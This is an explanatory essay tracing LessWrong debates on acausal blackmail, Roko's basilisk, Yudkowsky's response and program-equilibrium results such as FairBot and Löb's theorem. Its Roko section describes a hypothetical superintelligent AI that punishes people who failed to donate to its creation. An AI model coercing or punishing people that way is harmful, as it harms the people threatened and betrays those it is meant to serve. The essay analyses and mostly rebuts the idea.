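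A blackmailer with many targets might have a reason to persist even when he expects a refusal. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) describes a player who would use a nuclear bomb even on a rock, which cannot respond to threats, to convince his other victims to surrender. The baron's calculation omits this motive because the countess is his only target. If he had a hundred other people to blackmail, he might accept a loss of 100 units to make an example of her. Gauthier's firm had a similar reason to retaliate against competitors at a loss.

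### Whether it matters who commits first

FAWS had begun the discussion by asking what would stop the countess from having precommitted never to respond to blackmail. One reply was that whoever precommits first wins. If the baron has already committed himself to revealing the affair unless she pays, a later commitment by the countess does not help her, because he will carry out his threat anyway. Her commitment helps only if he knows about it before he makes the threat.

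Another commenter denied that "first" meant anything for such agents, because an agent's source code determines what it will do in every situation, including those that never arise. The countess's code either leads her to refuse blackmail or does not, and this was already true before she thought about the question. She can discover the fact and show it to the baron, but on this view she never makes it true.

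Other participants objected that agents can change. A program can rewrite its own code, and a person may consider a plan, lose her nerve, and then resolve five minutes later to carry it out. The sceptic answered that the original code already determined whether the agent would rewrite itself, so the other party should try to learn about the original code. If the countess would refuse to pay a baron who had rewritten himself to blackmail her, and he could see this in her code, he would have no reason to rewrite himself.

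They tested the idea on counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 because of how a coin landed. FAWS was committed to paying. The sceptic asked whether it would matter if the predictor had tossed the coin a thousand years earlier, before FAWS had committed to anything. FAWS said no, because what mattered was when one learned about the situation. On this account, an agent gains by committing first only if the other party learns of the commitment before settling on her own policy, and is then tempted to make an exception.

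An agent whose policy already covered such cases would not be tempted. One commenter suggested a simple way to achieve this, which he described as a kind of "free precommitment". Whenever an agent wishes it had committed earlier to doing something, it should just do it. A countess who followed this advice would refuse to pay even if she had never thought about blackmail before the baron threatened her. This is close to the updateless view. Parfit would have objected that a disposition can be worth having without making each act that follows from it rational.

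By the end, FAWS and the sceptic largely agreed that timing matters for a specific commitment, such as never paying Baron Chastity, because an agent can make one only after foreseeing the situation. They also largely agreed that timing doesn't matter for a general policy that both parties had before they learned of each other. FAWS still thought humans should make specific commitments too, for their psychological effect.

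This does not determine which policy prevails if the countess's is to refuse all threats and the baron's is to carry his out regardless. One reader foresaw a "precommitment arms race", an early description of what later writers called a commitment race. The countess could commit to publishing the whole story if the baron tried to blackmail her, and he could commit to blackmailing her no matter what. They might keep making such commitments until one gave way or both were ruined.

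## The advice of July 2010 not to think about blackmailers in detail

Four months after the workshop model appeared, a LessWrong contributor called Roko applied the case of Alice and Bob to a future AI and people alive in 2010. In a short, angry reply, Yudkowsky made several claims that later readers often treated as one.

### Roko's argument

On 22 July 2010, Roko observed in *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden* that markets pay people to do things that benefit others, but that charities have no comparable way to reward donors. The next day he posted some ideas for easing the burden this places on altruists, and in the same post he described an incentive to donate that nobody would want.

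The incentive came from a type of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed. It would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Roko's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
2. Donations towards reducing existential risks, such as human extinction, would make it more likely that the AI is ever built.
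3. The AI might therefore have precommitted to punishing anyone who knew about these risks but gave less than all of their disposable income. People who foresaw this would give more.
4. By the time the AI exists, punishing anyone is too late to affect a donation. But an AI that follows an acausal decision theory might do it anyway, as Bob might if he follows TDT or UDT.

People who had never heard of the risks would have nothing to fear. Roko thought that the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they had a better chance of simulating the AI in their heads. He called the policy unjust, but also very utilitarian.

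An AI designed to carry out human wishes would thus treat some of its own supporters worst, and Roko concluded that nobody should build one. A commenter said such threats would lead a mob with pitchforks to storm the Singularity Institute, not donate to it. Roko answered that he sided with the mob. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or donate to reduce existential risks.

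*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 LessWrong post, quotes this exchange because many websites had reported the argument backwards. Roko claimed that this AI, if built, would punish people who gave too little. Someone who believes that could decide either to donate or to oppose the AI. Several websites described Roko as urging people to obey, although he had argued against building the AI.

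Roko did offer worried donors a way out, which may have added to the confusion. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site often hostile to LessWrong, describes his proposal, which relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away the winnings. In some branch she would win and donate a fortune, which would count as doing her part. Roko named the post after this "Quantum Billionaire Trick". He answered "sure" when someone asked whether he was really doing all this.

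Other users rejected the argument, mainly on the grounds that the AI, like a Bob who follows CDT, would see punishment as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands. Such a threat might also make the AI less likely to be built, as the remark about the mob suggests.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's advice is about distant superintelligences of any kind. His comment, which LessWrong has preserved on its wiki, hardly discusses donors or CEV. He explained years later that he had thought it obvious that no AI based on CEV would use torture or blackmail, because both are contrary to ordinary human values. He had automatically generalised from Roko's scenario to every scenario like it, and had forgotten that his readers might not.

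He told Roko, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that are considering whether to blackmail him. Doing so, he wrote, was "the only possible thing which gives them a motive to follow through". The comment does not derive this claim, but the earlier work on threats makes it possible to reconstruct an argument for it:

1. Following through costs the blackmailer something, and after a refusal it has nothing left to gain from that target.
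2. A policy of really following through is therefore worth adopting only if it makes the target more likely to comply than a bluff would.
3. The target receives no message and sees no track record, so the blackmailer's real policy can make a difference to her choice only through her own model of the blackmailer.
4. If her model is too crude to tell a blackmailer that would follow through from one that is bluffing, she will make the same choice in either case.
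5. A target who has no accurate model therefore gives the blackmailer no motive to follow through.

The argument can be put as a formula, which is also a reconstruction and does not appear in Yudkowsky's comment. The blackmailer should follow through only if

B × (p − q) > C

Here B is what the blackmailer gains if the target complies, and C is what it expects to lose by having a policy of following through. The target complies with probability p if the policy is real and q if it is a bluff. The comparison has to be with a bluff because, as Yudkowsky noted in 2014, any blackmailer would prefer to be believed without having to follow through.

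If B is 1,000 and C is 1, following through is worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than 0.001. The table applies this threshold to four imaginary targets.

| Target | p | q | B × (p − q) | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never complies | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is very frightened, but has only a vague idea of the blackmailer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Can barely tell a real policy from a bluff | 0.5004 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
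| Can sometimes tell a real policy from a bluff | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | Yes |

The most instructive case is the frightened target, who will probably do what she imagines the blackmailer wants. She would do it just as readily for a bluffer, so no distant mind has any reason to harm her. Fear raises both p and q, and only the difference between them matters. The advice therefore depends on the words "in sufficient detail". Yudkowsky did not say that a passing thought about a blackmailer, or even a long period of worry, would give it a motive. In the same comment he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about blackmailers this way knew the sufficient detail, and added that he was not sure he knew it himself.

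The threshold of 0.001 is low only because of the numbers chosen. It equals C divided by B, so if C were 100 instead of 1, p would have to exceed q by more than 0.1. But a powerful mind might give up very little by punishing, compared with the value of what it wants, so the threshold could still be low. The argument is therefore most secure when the target's choice does not depend on the real policy at all, and even a slight dependence weakens it.

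C also depends on the target. If the blackmailer punishes only refusals, then the more often the target complies, the less the blackmailer loses on average from a policy of following through, and it loses nothing if she is certain to comply. This is why the baron could threaten the countess so freely.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument assumes that an agent loses something by punishing people. An agent that enjoyed punishing people would not need the kind of motive Yudkowsky described. It would punish them whether or not this influenced them, so in Parfit's terms it would be giving a warning rather than blackmailing them. It would then not matter whether a person thought about the agent in detail.

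A blackmailer with many targets also has no reason to punish one as an example to the others unless some of them have modelled it in detail. A bully can make an example of someone because other people see it or hear about it. People who have no causal contact with the blackmailer cannot, so the punishment would influence them only if they had already modelled the blackmailer well enough to predict it.

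The target need not have built that model, however. If one person correctly worked out how a distant mind would reason and published the result, readers could in principle rely on it without repeating the work. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky was so angry that Roko had published the idea. Roko thought he had found something that might put people at risk if they learned of it, and he posted it on a public website. According to Yudkowsky, this was wrong given what Roko believed, even though this particular argument failed.

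### Whether refusing is enough

Yudkowsky also wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which one would "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". This extended his rule from the March workshop to distant minds. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of policies in which no party could do better by changing only its own policy. If a target never gives in, a blackmailer that can predict this does best to leave her alone. If it leaves her alone, she has no reason to start giving in.

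This claim is independent of the claim about modelling. One could accept that detailed modelling is what creates a motive but believe that every rational agent gives in to a credible threat, in which case modelling would be very dangerous for everyone able to do it. One could also accept that rational agents ignore blackmail but deny that thinking about a blackmailer does any harm.

In the formula, p and q are both zero for a target who reliably refuses, however well she understands the blackmailer. If the blackmailer can predict her, she gains no protection by not thinking about the blackmailer. But for a target who would yield to a threat she knew to be real, detailed modelling makes p larger than q, and avoiding it keeps them equal. So the advice not to model matters only to someone who would or might yield.

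Many people would fall into that group, if only because they have never had to find out. Resolving never to give in to blackmail is easier than being sure of keeping the resolution under pressure. A person doesn't need the same resolve to avoid modelling the blackmailer. The two precautions also work well together, because a person can adopt a general policy of refusing threats without studying anyone who might make one.

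The RationalWiki article emphasizes refusal more, arguing that it should protect a person as it protects Parfit's threat-ignorers. It adds that if the superintelligence's simulation of her were too poor to predict her refusal, it would also be too poor to show which deals she would accept, or else it would be so unlike her that punishing it would not punish her.

This reasoning is convincing when the blackmailer can predict her fully or not at all, but weaker in between. A blackmailer with a rough idea of her character might think she would probably refuse but not be certain, as the baron would have to if he could not read the countess's code. Not modelling the blackmailer then gives even a firm refuser some extra protection, because if her choice cannot depend on whether the threat is real, the blackmailer does not need to know whether she would have refused.

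There is also a problem with calling the equilibrium obvious, because it is not the only one. If a blackmailer always follows through and its target always yields to such blackmailers, the target would do worse by refusing and the blackmailer would do worse by giving up blackmail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents with visible source code that can simulate each other perfectly. At first sight, two outcomes seem equally plausible for them. The target may refuse, and the threatener, seeing this, may not bother to make a threat. Or the threatener may verifiably commit to following through, and the target, seeing that, may give in.

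In *Todays xkcd*, a 2014 discussion of a webcomic that mentioned Roko's idea, one LessWrong user recommended a known policy of never giving in. Another asked what would happen if the blackmailer precommitted anyway. Yudkowsky's equilibrium exists, but its existence does not show that the parties will reach it.

He did not claim to have shown this. He recommended not thinking about distant blackmailers "until we have a better worked-out version of TDT" and can prove the point formally. The advice was a provisional precaution in case the equilibrium turned out not to hold. No proof has followed. According to the LessWrong wiki, nobody has formally solved the problem of defining a blackmail-free equilibrium, but nobody has formally shown that any of the logical decision theories gives in to blackmail either.

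*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a set of questions and answers for anxious readers, reaches the same practical advice without relying on any equilibrium. If acausal trade is risky for humans, thinking about it is dangerous and people should avoid it. If it is not risky, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This dilemma leaves out the possibility that the danger is real and that someone could escape it by thinking carefully. The post acknowledges this but calls it unlikely, on the grounds that such extortion does not work on humans. It also suggests that people who study the subject to feel safe usually become more anxious, because they can always think of another special case that nobody has addressed.

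### Leaving good trades to a friendly AI

Refusing to model distant minds has the same drawback as Schelling's other ways of being unavailable, since it blocks good offers as well as threats. Someone who knows a distant agent well enough to trade with it may also know it well enough to be blackmailed by it. A person who follows Yudkowsky's advice therefore gives up whatever she could have gained from acausal trade.

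Yudkowsky advised people to leave any such trades that were worth making to a friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence that can be trusted to pursue good ends. It could presumably model other superintelligences far better than a human can, and he expected a well-designed agent to resist blackmail while still accepting ordinary bargains. He also doubted that humans knew enough to make such trades, so they would probably lose little by waiting.

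He added that a friendly AI would probably also cancel out the effects of anything people had done because of true, rather than imagined, blackmail. If someone had served a blackmailer's goals out of fear, the friendly AI could work against those goals by the same amount. This would reduce B, the gain from compliance, so a blackmailer that foresaw it would have less reason to make the threat. The friendly AI would not need to do this for imagined blackmail, because no distant mind formed its policy in the hope of profiting from it.

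How much this would help depends on how likely the blackmailer thinks it is. Suppose again that B is 1,000 and C is 1, and that the blackmailer expects a friendly AI to wipe out the whole gain with probability r. Compliance is then worth 1,000 × (1 − r) on average. If p exceeds q by 0.1, r must be at least 0.99 to remove the motive. If p exceeds q by 0.002, an r of 0.5 is enough. A plan to cancel the gains from blackmail could therefore offset a small dependence on the blackmailer's real policy, but it would need to be close to certain to offset a large one.

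This part of the comment is the most speculative, because it assumes that people will build a friendly AI and that the AI will be able to tell which past actions were responses to true blackmail. The advice for individuals does not depend on either assumption, because a person who has not modelled a blackmailer in detail has given it no motive to blackmail them, whether or not anyone builds a friendly AI.

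### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and its comments, within four hours according to RationalWiki, and banned the topic from LessWrong. He explained in his comment that he wanted to spare people nightmares, since Roko had mentioned someone at the Singularity Institute who was already having them, and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on their threats. He later posted a notice saying that the original post had psychologically harmed at least some readers. He wrote that this would justify removing it even if everything it discussed turned out to be false, as he hoped.

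The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that can kill with a glance. David Langford had used the word "basilisk" in his 1988 science fiction story "BLIT" for an image that harms anyone who sees it.

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He worried that the post resembled a large class of other ideas, one of which might survive the obvious objections, and he thought none of them could benefit anyone. If learning an idea has no upside, even a small chance of harm is a reason not to spread it, so he considered the probability of Roko's version irrelevant. He also admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish, and that he should have made it clear that his anger did not mean he agreed.

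This explanation accounts for the deletion better than the ban. Roko's post may have had no upside, but discussing why it was wrong had one for people who had already read it. The RationalWiki article points out that the deleted threads were mostly counterarguments, so removing them left worried readers with fewer places to find reassurance. Some of those readers began writing to RationalWiki's editors for help. The 2015 LessWrong post criticises Yudkowsky on similar grounds. If he thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If he did not think so, a lasting ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information.

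The ban also made the idea famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, claiming that Yudkowsky and other leading members believed that merely knowing about the idea made it more likely to come true. RationalWiki was the main source on the episode for several years, because LessWrong users could not explain their views on their own site. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* reported that at least some LessWrong users accepted all the assumptions that would make the idea dangerous. According to the LessWrong wiki page, none of the publications making such claims had offered any evidence apart from the moderation. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

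Some people found the idea disturbing. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 9% of those who answered said they had felt some anxiety about it, and another 12% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The other 79% said they had felt none. Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, about 72% of respondents said no, 23% said yes but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% said yes. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are hard to reconcile with the report that LessWrong as a whole believed the argument.

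Roko later rejected his own argument. In 2020 he compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, and Roko said his argument failed for the same reason.

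## How much modelling a real threat would need, 2011 to 2014

Yudkowsky told people not to think about distant blackmailers "in sufficient detail", but he did not say how much detail would be sufficient. His warning would apply to everyone who had heard of Roko's post if a vague idea of a blackmailer were enough, but it may apply to no one alive today if the threat requires an accurate model of a mind far more capable than a human's.

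### Manfred's table

A LessWrong contributor called Manfred, the username that Charlie Steiner used at the time, reduced the problem to a game between an AI and a human. The human can give in to the AI's demand or refuse it. The AI can be "horrible", meaning that it would punish a refusal, or not. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | AI is horrible | AI is not horrible |
|---|---|---|
| Human gives in | (10, −1) | (11, −1) |
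| Human refuses | (−1, −10) | (0, 0) |

Whatever the human does, the AI gets 1 more by not being horrible. It gets 11 instead of 10 if she gives in, and 0 instead of −1 if she refuses. Being horrible is therefore a dominated strategy, and an AI that cares only about these payoffs will not choose it. A human who works this out expects no punishment, so she refuses and gets 0 instead of −1. Refusal without punishment is the only equilibrium in this game.

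Armstrong's baron, by contrast, profits from blackmail. One reason is that he loses nothing if his threat succeeds, whereas Manfred's AI gives up one unit by being horrible even if the human gives in. More importantly, the countess knows the baron's tactic when she chooses, but Manfred's human does not know the AI's. If she did, she would give in to a horrible AI, because she would rather lose 1 than 10, and she would refuse any other. The AI would then get 10 by being horrible and 0 otherwise. The dominance argument assumes that her choice stays the same whatever the AI's policy is, so it fails if her choice depends on that policy.

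The earlier condition for follow-through shows how strong this dependence would have to be, although Manfred's argument does not need the calculation. In this game the AI gains 11 if the human gives in and loses 1 by being horrible. Let p be her chance of giving in to a horrible AI, and q her chance of giving in to one that is not horrible. The AI does better by being horrible only if p exceeds q by more than 1/11, or about 0.09.

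### Simulating a mind or proving one fact about it

Commenters on Manfred's post disagreed about what a human would have to do before her choice depended on the AI's policy. One view was that she would have to simulate the AI, working through its reasoning closely enough to reach the answer it would reach, as Alice does with Bob's code and the countess's program does with the baron's. No human could do this with a superintelligence. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* similarly argues that vaguely imagining a future AI is not simulating it. Its author would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to simulate one.

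The other view was that a human need only prove one fact about how the AI decides, namely that it punishes people who refuse. Proving a fact about a procedure can be far easier than running it. Anyone can tell that the product of a million even numbers is even without multiplying them. Someone who could never predict a chess program's next move might still be able to prove from its code that the move will be legal. On this view, a human might model the blackmailer in enough detail for a real threat without being able to think nearly as well as it does.

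The mathematician Andrew Critch later said something similar about acausal trade, in a passage that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes. Stories about such trade often involve one civilisation simulating another, which is simulating the first, and so on. Critch thinks this would be very inefficient. Each civilisation could instead write an argument about the other, and some of these arguments need only a few lines, even though each refers to the other. This claim draws on technical work about computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma.

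### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and credits the idea to two papers from the 1980s. If mutual cooperation pays each player $10 and mutual defection pays $1, as in the wiki's example, two CliqueBots earn $10 each. A player who submitted any other program would face a defector and earn at most $1. Cooperation is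 therefore stable, even though the game is played only once.

CliqueBot does not have to understand its opponent, since it only compares its opponent's code with its own. But this makes its cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other copy defect, even though the comment does not change how the code runs.

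A more flexible program might simulate its opponent to predict what the opponent will do. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Armstrong's programs avoid this because the countess's program treats the baron's tactic as fixed, which is also why she ends up paying him.

### Cooperation by proof

The proof-seeking FairBot avoids both problems because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof must follow from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of assumptions about whole numbers. (Code can be represented as a number, so a claim about what a program will do can be written as a claim about numbers.) As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

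Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate. His proof uses a theorem by the logician M. H. Löb, who showed that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have each submitted a FairBot. Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates, and B the statement that Ben's does. The argument that Barasz and colleagues give runs as follows:

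1. If A is provable, Ben's program will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, Ann's program will find a proof and cooperate, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, then by steps 1 and 2 it is true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "A and B".
5. Each program can therefore find the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

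Step 4 gets an unconditional conclusion from a conditional statement. Löb's theorem does this with a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose that L is provable. Then the system can prove this conditional, and it can also prove that L is provable, because it can check a proof of L. Together these give a proof of P. By assumption, P is true if it is provable, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L, and P follows.

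The argument is finite, and neither program has to run the other. The programs cooperate rather than defect because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

A real computer cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but a FairBot that checks every proof up to some length will also cooperate with another FairBot if the limit is high enough. Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same method to derive a program equilibrium between two FairBots. If Ann replaced hers with a program that defected against Ben's, his would find no proof that hers would cooperate, and she would earn $1 instead of $10.

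### What the programs have to know

Each FairBot needs the exact source code that the other will run and enough time to find the proof. Barasz and colleagues emphasize how artificial this is, especially the perfectly reliable exchange of code, and add that the computations might be intractably long. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They also see no direct implications for dealings between humans, whose ability to read each other has "only the slightest analogy" to that of these programs.

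Replacing simulation with proof therefore reduces how much a human would have to think about a distant superintelligence, but it does not give her the information she lacks. She might well be able to follow a five-step proof about a program whose code she could read, but she has no code for a mind that does not exist yet or is too far away to observe. To prove that it would punish her, she would need an argument that applied to every such mind, or at least to a type that she had other reasons to expect.

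### From cooperation to threats

Barasz and colleagues did not study threats. They listed more complicated games as an open problem. They observed that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, but did not show how to resolve them. Neither source applies proof-seeking programs to Manfred's payoffs, but doing so gives an idea of the difficulty.

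Suppose the target can submit one of two programs. One gives in only if it can prove that the AI is horrible, and the other always refuses. The AI can either be horrible only if it can prove that the target will give in, or be horrible regardless.

| AI's program | Target's program | Result | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horrible only if it proves that the target gives in | Gives in only if it proves that the AI is horrible | (10, −1) | The target |
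| Horrible only if it proves that the target gives in | Always refuses | (0, 0) | Neither |
| Horrible regardless | Gives in only if it proves that the AI is horrible | (10, −1) | Neither |
| Horrible regardless | Always refuses | (−1, −10) | Both |

In the top row each program acts on a proof about the other, as two FairBots do, so by Löb's theorem the AI is horrible and the target gives in. In this sense the method carries over from cooperation to threats. But the result is not an equilibrium, because the target would do better with a program that always refuses. The AI would check that program and find no proof that she gives in, so it would not be horrible, and she would get 0 instead of −1. Ann has no such reason to give up her FairBot.

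The AI can succeed if it is horrible regardless of what it could prove about the target, since giving in is then her best response. So there are two equilibria, as there were for agents that can simulate each other. In one, the target refuses and is left alone, and in the other, she gives in. If both parties try to be the one that never adjusts, they end up in the bottom row, which is the danger in a commitment race.

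A human who knows only a distant AI's payoffs and that it is rational cannot deduce that it would follow through on a threat, because a rational AI with those payoffs might end up in either of the two equilibria. She would also need to know something about its particular program, or about how such minds settle on their policies.

But no program can protect its owner against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that one program can reward or punish another for any feature of its code. A program could punish everyone who refuses threats, or everyone who gives in. They doubt that such arbitrary opponents would arise naturally, and think an agent is more likely to meet programs that ignore predictions altogether or respond to them in some sensible way.

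### Yudkowsky's statement of 2014

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he thought Roko's idea did not work. He began with the familiar objection that punishing someone for a past choice would waste resources. CDT supports this objection, but he acknowledged that most theories that let rational agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cast doubt on it. He therefore described another obstacle, which applies even if the blackmailer follows a theory like TDT.

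The obstacle is that a blackmailer would rather be believed without following through, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would rather defect while the other cooperates. In this comparison, bluffing corresponds to defecting, and really following through corresponds to cooperating. Manfred's payoffs fit it well on the AI's side:

| Outcome | Counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
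|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives in to a bluff | Only the human cooperates | 11 | −1 |
| Human gives in to a real threat | Both cooperate | 10 | −1 |
| Human refuses, and the AI was bluffing | Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Human refuses, and the threat was real | Only the AI cooperates | −1 | −10 |

The AI ranks these four outcomes in the same order as a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Like that player, it has a reason to cooperate only if the other party can tell whether it will. If she cannot tell a bluff from a real threat, the AI does better to bluff.

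The human's payoffs in Manfred's game differ from those in a prisoner's dilemma. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both have a reason to make themselves easy to verify and to learn about each other. The human gets −1 if both "cooperate" and 0 if both "defect", so she has no reason to help make the threat credible. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he asked why anyone would go to such lengths to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

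As he understood the situation, it was also true that no human, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He thought two AIs might overcome the obstacle if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate.

The statement does not specify what knowledge a person would need, so it is hard to check the claim that nobody has it. Readers also cannot evaluate the other obstacles Yudkowsky mentioned, because he chose not to describe them in case the reasoning he had given contained an exploitable flaw. The work on program equilibrium gives his claim some support, because even programs designed to cooperate have to read each other's code. However, that work concerns proof, and a blackmailer might not need its target to have proof. In Manfred's game it needs only a difference of about 0.09 between p and q, and later critics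 argued that a fairly crude model could be enough to produce that difference.

The claim is also about the people and machines of 2014. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* still presents it as a fairly good explanation of why such extortion doesn't work on humans. A commenter there agreed that it probably doesn't, but worried about what would happen after advanced AI is developed, when this reassurance would no longer apply.

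### People who would give in to a bluff

Yudkowsky's argument gives people with a poor model of the blackmailer a good reason not to expect punishment, but they can still harm themselves by giving in. In Manfred's table, a human who gives in to a bluff gets −1 when she could have had 0, and the AI gets 11, its best possible result. A distant AI would not have to do anything to get this result. It cannot send her a message, so the "bluff" consists entirely of what she imagines about it. If she gave away her savings out of fear, she would lose them whether or not any such AI existed.

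PrudentBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues designed, shows why a blackmailer would not bother to make its threat real for someone like this. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which they regard as a waste because that program would have cooperated anyway. PrudentBot therefore requires a second proof before it cooperates, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. A blackmailer that applied a similar test would check whether its target would refuse a bluffer. If she would give in to a bluffer as well, it could avoid the effort of following through. She would be safe from punishment, but only because she would hand over what it wants without a real threat.

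She can avoid that loss by reasoning that if she cannot tell a bluff from a real policy, the AI has no motive to be horrible. She should therefore expect that it is not, and refuse. With Manfred's payoffs, giving in loses her 1 for sure, while refusing loses her 10 only if the AI is horrible, so refusing is better as long as she thinks the chance of that is below one in ten.

That threshold shrinks as the imagined punishment grows, and someone who imagines an unlimited punishment may feel that no argument could make the chance small enough. The many-gods reply, which Roko later adopted, helps them more than the reply about bluffing, because a larger punishment gives them no more reason to obey one imagined mind than another that demands the opposite.

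Neither reply helps someone much if their fear does not depend on the arguments. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that such readers look after their sleep and exercise and consider seeing a therapist. It also suggests asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person, to understand it well enough to move on.

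## Attempts to turn the rule into a theory, 2010 to 2019

Yudkowsky's rule, to make beneficial trades and ignore blackmail, is useful only to an agent that can distinguish the two. The agent also needs a reason to refuse that still holds after a threat arrives, when giving in looks like the smaller loss. Over the next decade, people who tried to build the rule into a decision theory never settled on a definition of blackmail. They found theories that recommend refusing it, but some academic philosophers thought that following this recommendation would be a terrible mistake.

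### Why the default should count

In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov doubted that "blackmail" referred to anything a decision theory could use. He began with the ordinary notion of a "default", which is what happens if the other party does nothing and which resembles Nozick's baseline. A blackmailer leaves his target with two options, both worse for her than the default and one better for him. In normal bargaining, the options offered are better for the recipient than the default.

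By the time she has to choose, he has already made the threat, so the default can no longer happen, and she can only pay or suffer the harm. Nesov asked why an impossible outcome should affect her choice. But if she disregards the default, she cannot tell a threat from a favour, and a man who refrains from blowing up her car seems to be helping her.

Nesov suspected that people label something blackmail only after they have concluded, by a mental process they do not understand, that it would be better not to cooperate. On his hypothesis, "blackmail" is how that conclusion feels from the inside. The advice not to respond to blackmail would then leave most of the difficult work of deciding when not to cooperate to intuition.

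A commenter replied that the blackmailer could have left the target alone, and would have been more likely to if she had committed to refusing. Nesov answered with another unreal alternative, in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity, gives her $1,000. She would prefer that too, so he asked why only the first alternative should count. The commenter said that a convincing commitment would have prevented the threat, whereas no commitment could bring the monster into existence. Nesov agreed that people reason this way but wanted to know what justified it.

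The commenter's answer shows why the default might matter. The target's policy can affect whether anyone threatens her, even if her choice after a threat comes too late to prevent it. A theory that compares policies can account for this without treating the default as an option she still has.

### Tests for telling threats from offers

Several people proposed ways to distinguish blackmail from trade. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that someone is a blackmailer if, in order to influence the target, he does something worse for himself than his best alternative to an agreement. A shopkeeper who keeps his goods when a customer won't pay is not a blackmailer by this test, because keeping them is his best option without a sale.

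A commenter on Nesov's post asked instead what the other party would do if he thought the target did not respond to incentives. If that would leave her better off, he is threatening her. Another commenter pointed out that the target wants traders to choose her and threateners to choose someone else, which suggests asking whether she would like people to make her such proposals. Nesov's best guess was similarly that someone faces blackmail when she wishes the situation were not happening, and that she does best by acting in whatever way makes that situation least probable.

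The commenters tested their ideas on the case of a stranger who will save a drowning child only if the target pays him $1,000. This feels like blackmail, although the stranger threatens only to do nothing.

Suppose he is kind and would otherwise have saved the child for free. Letting the child drown is worse for him than a rescue, and he threatens it only to get the money. If he had thought she ignored incentives, he would have jumped in, and she wishes he had never thought of charging. All three tests classify his demand as a threat. Now suppose he cares nothing for the child and dislikes getting wet. Walking away is his best alternative, he would do it if she ignored incentives, and she is glad that he will sell her a rescue, so the tests classify the same demand as an offer.

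Another commenter thought the default was saving the child, because that is what a person should do. On this view the demand is extortion whoever makes it. That fits the ordinary use of the word, but it would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to pay. If she refuses the indifferent stranger because he ought to help for free, the child drowns. Her refusal can work only on the kind stranger, who already counts as a threatener under the other tests.

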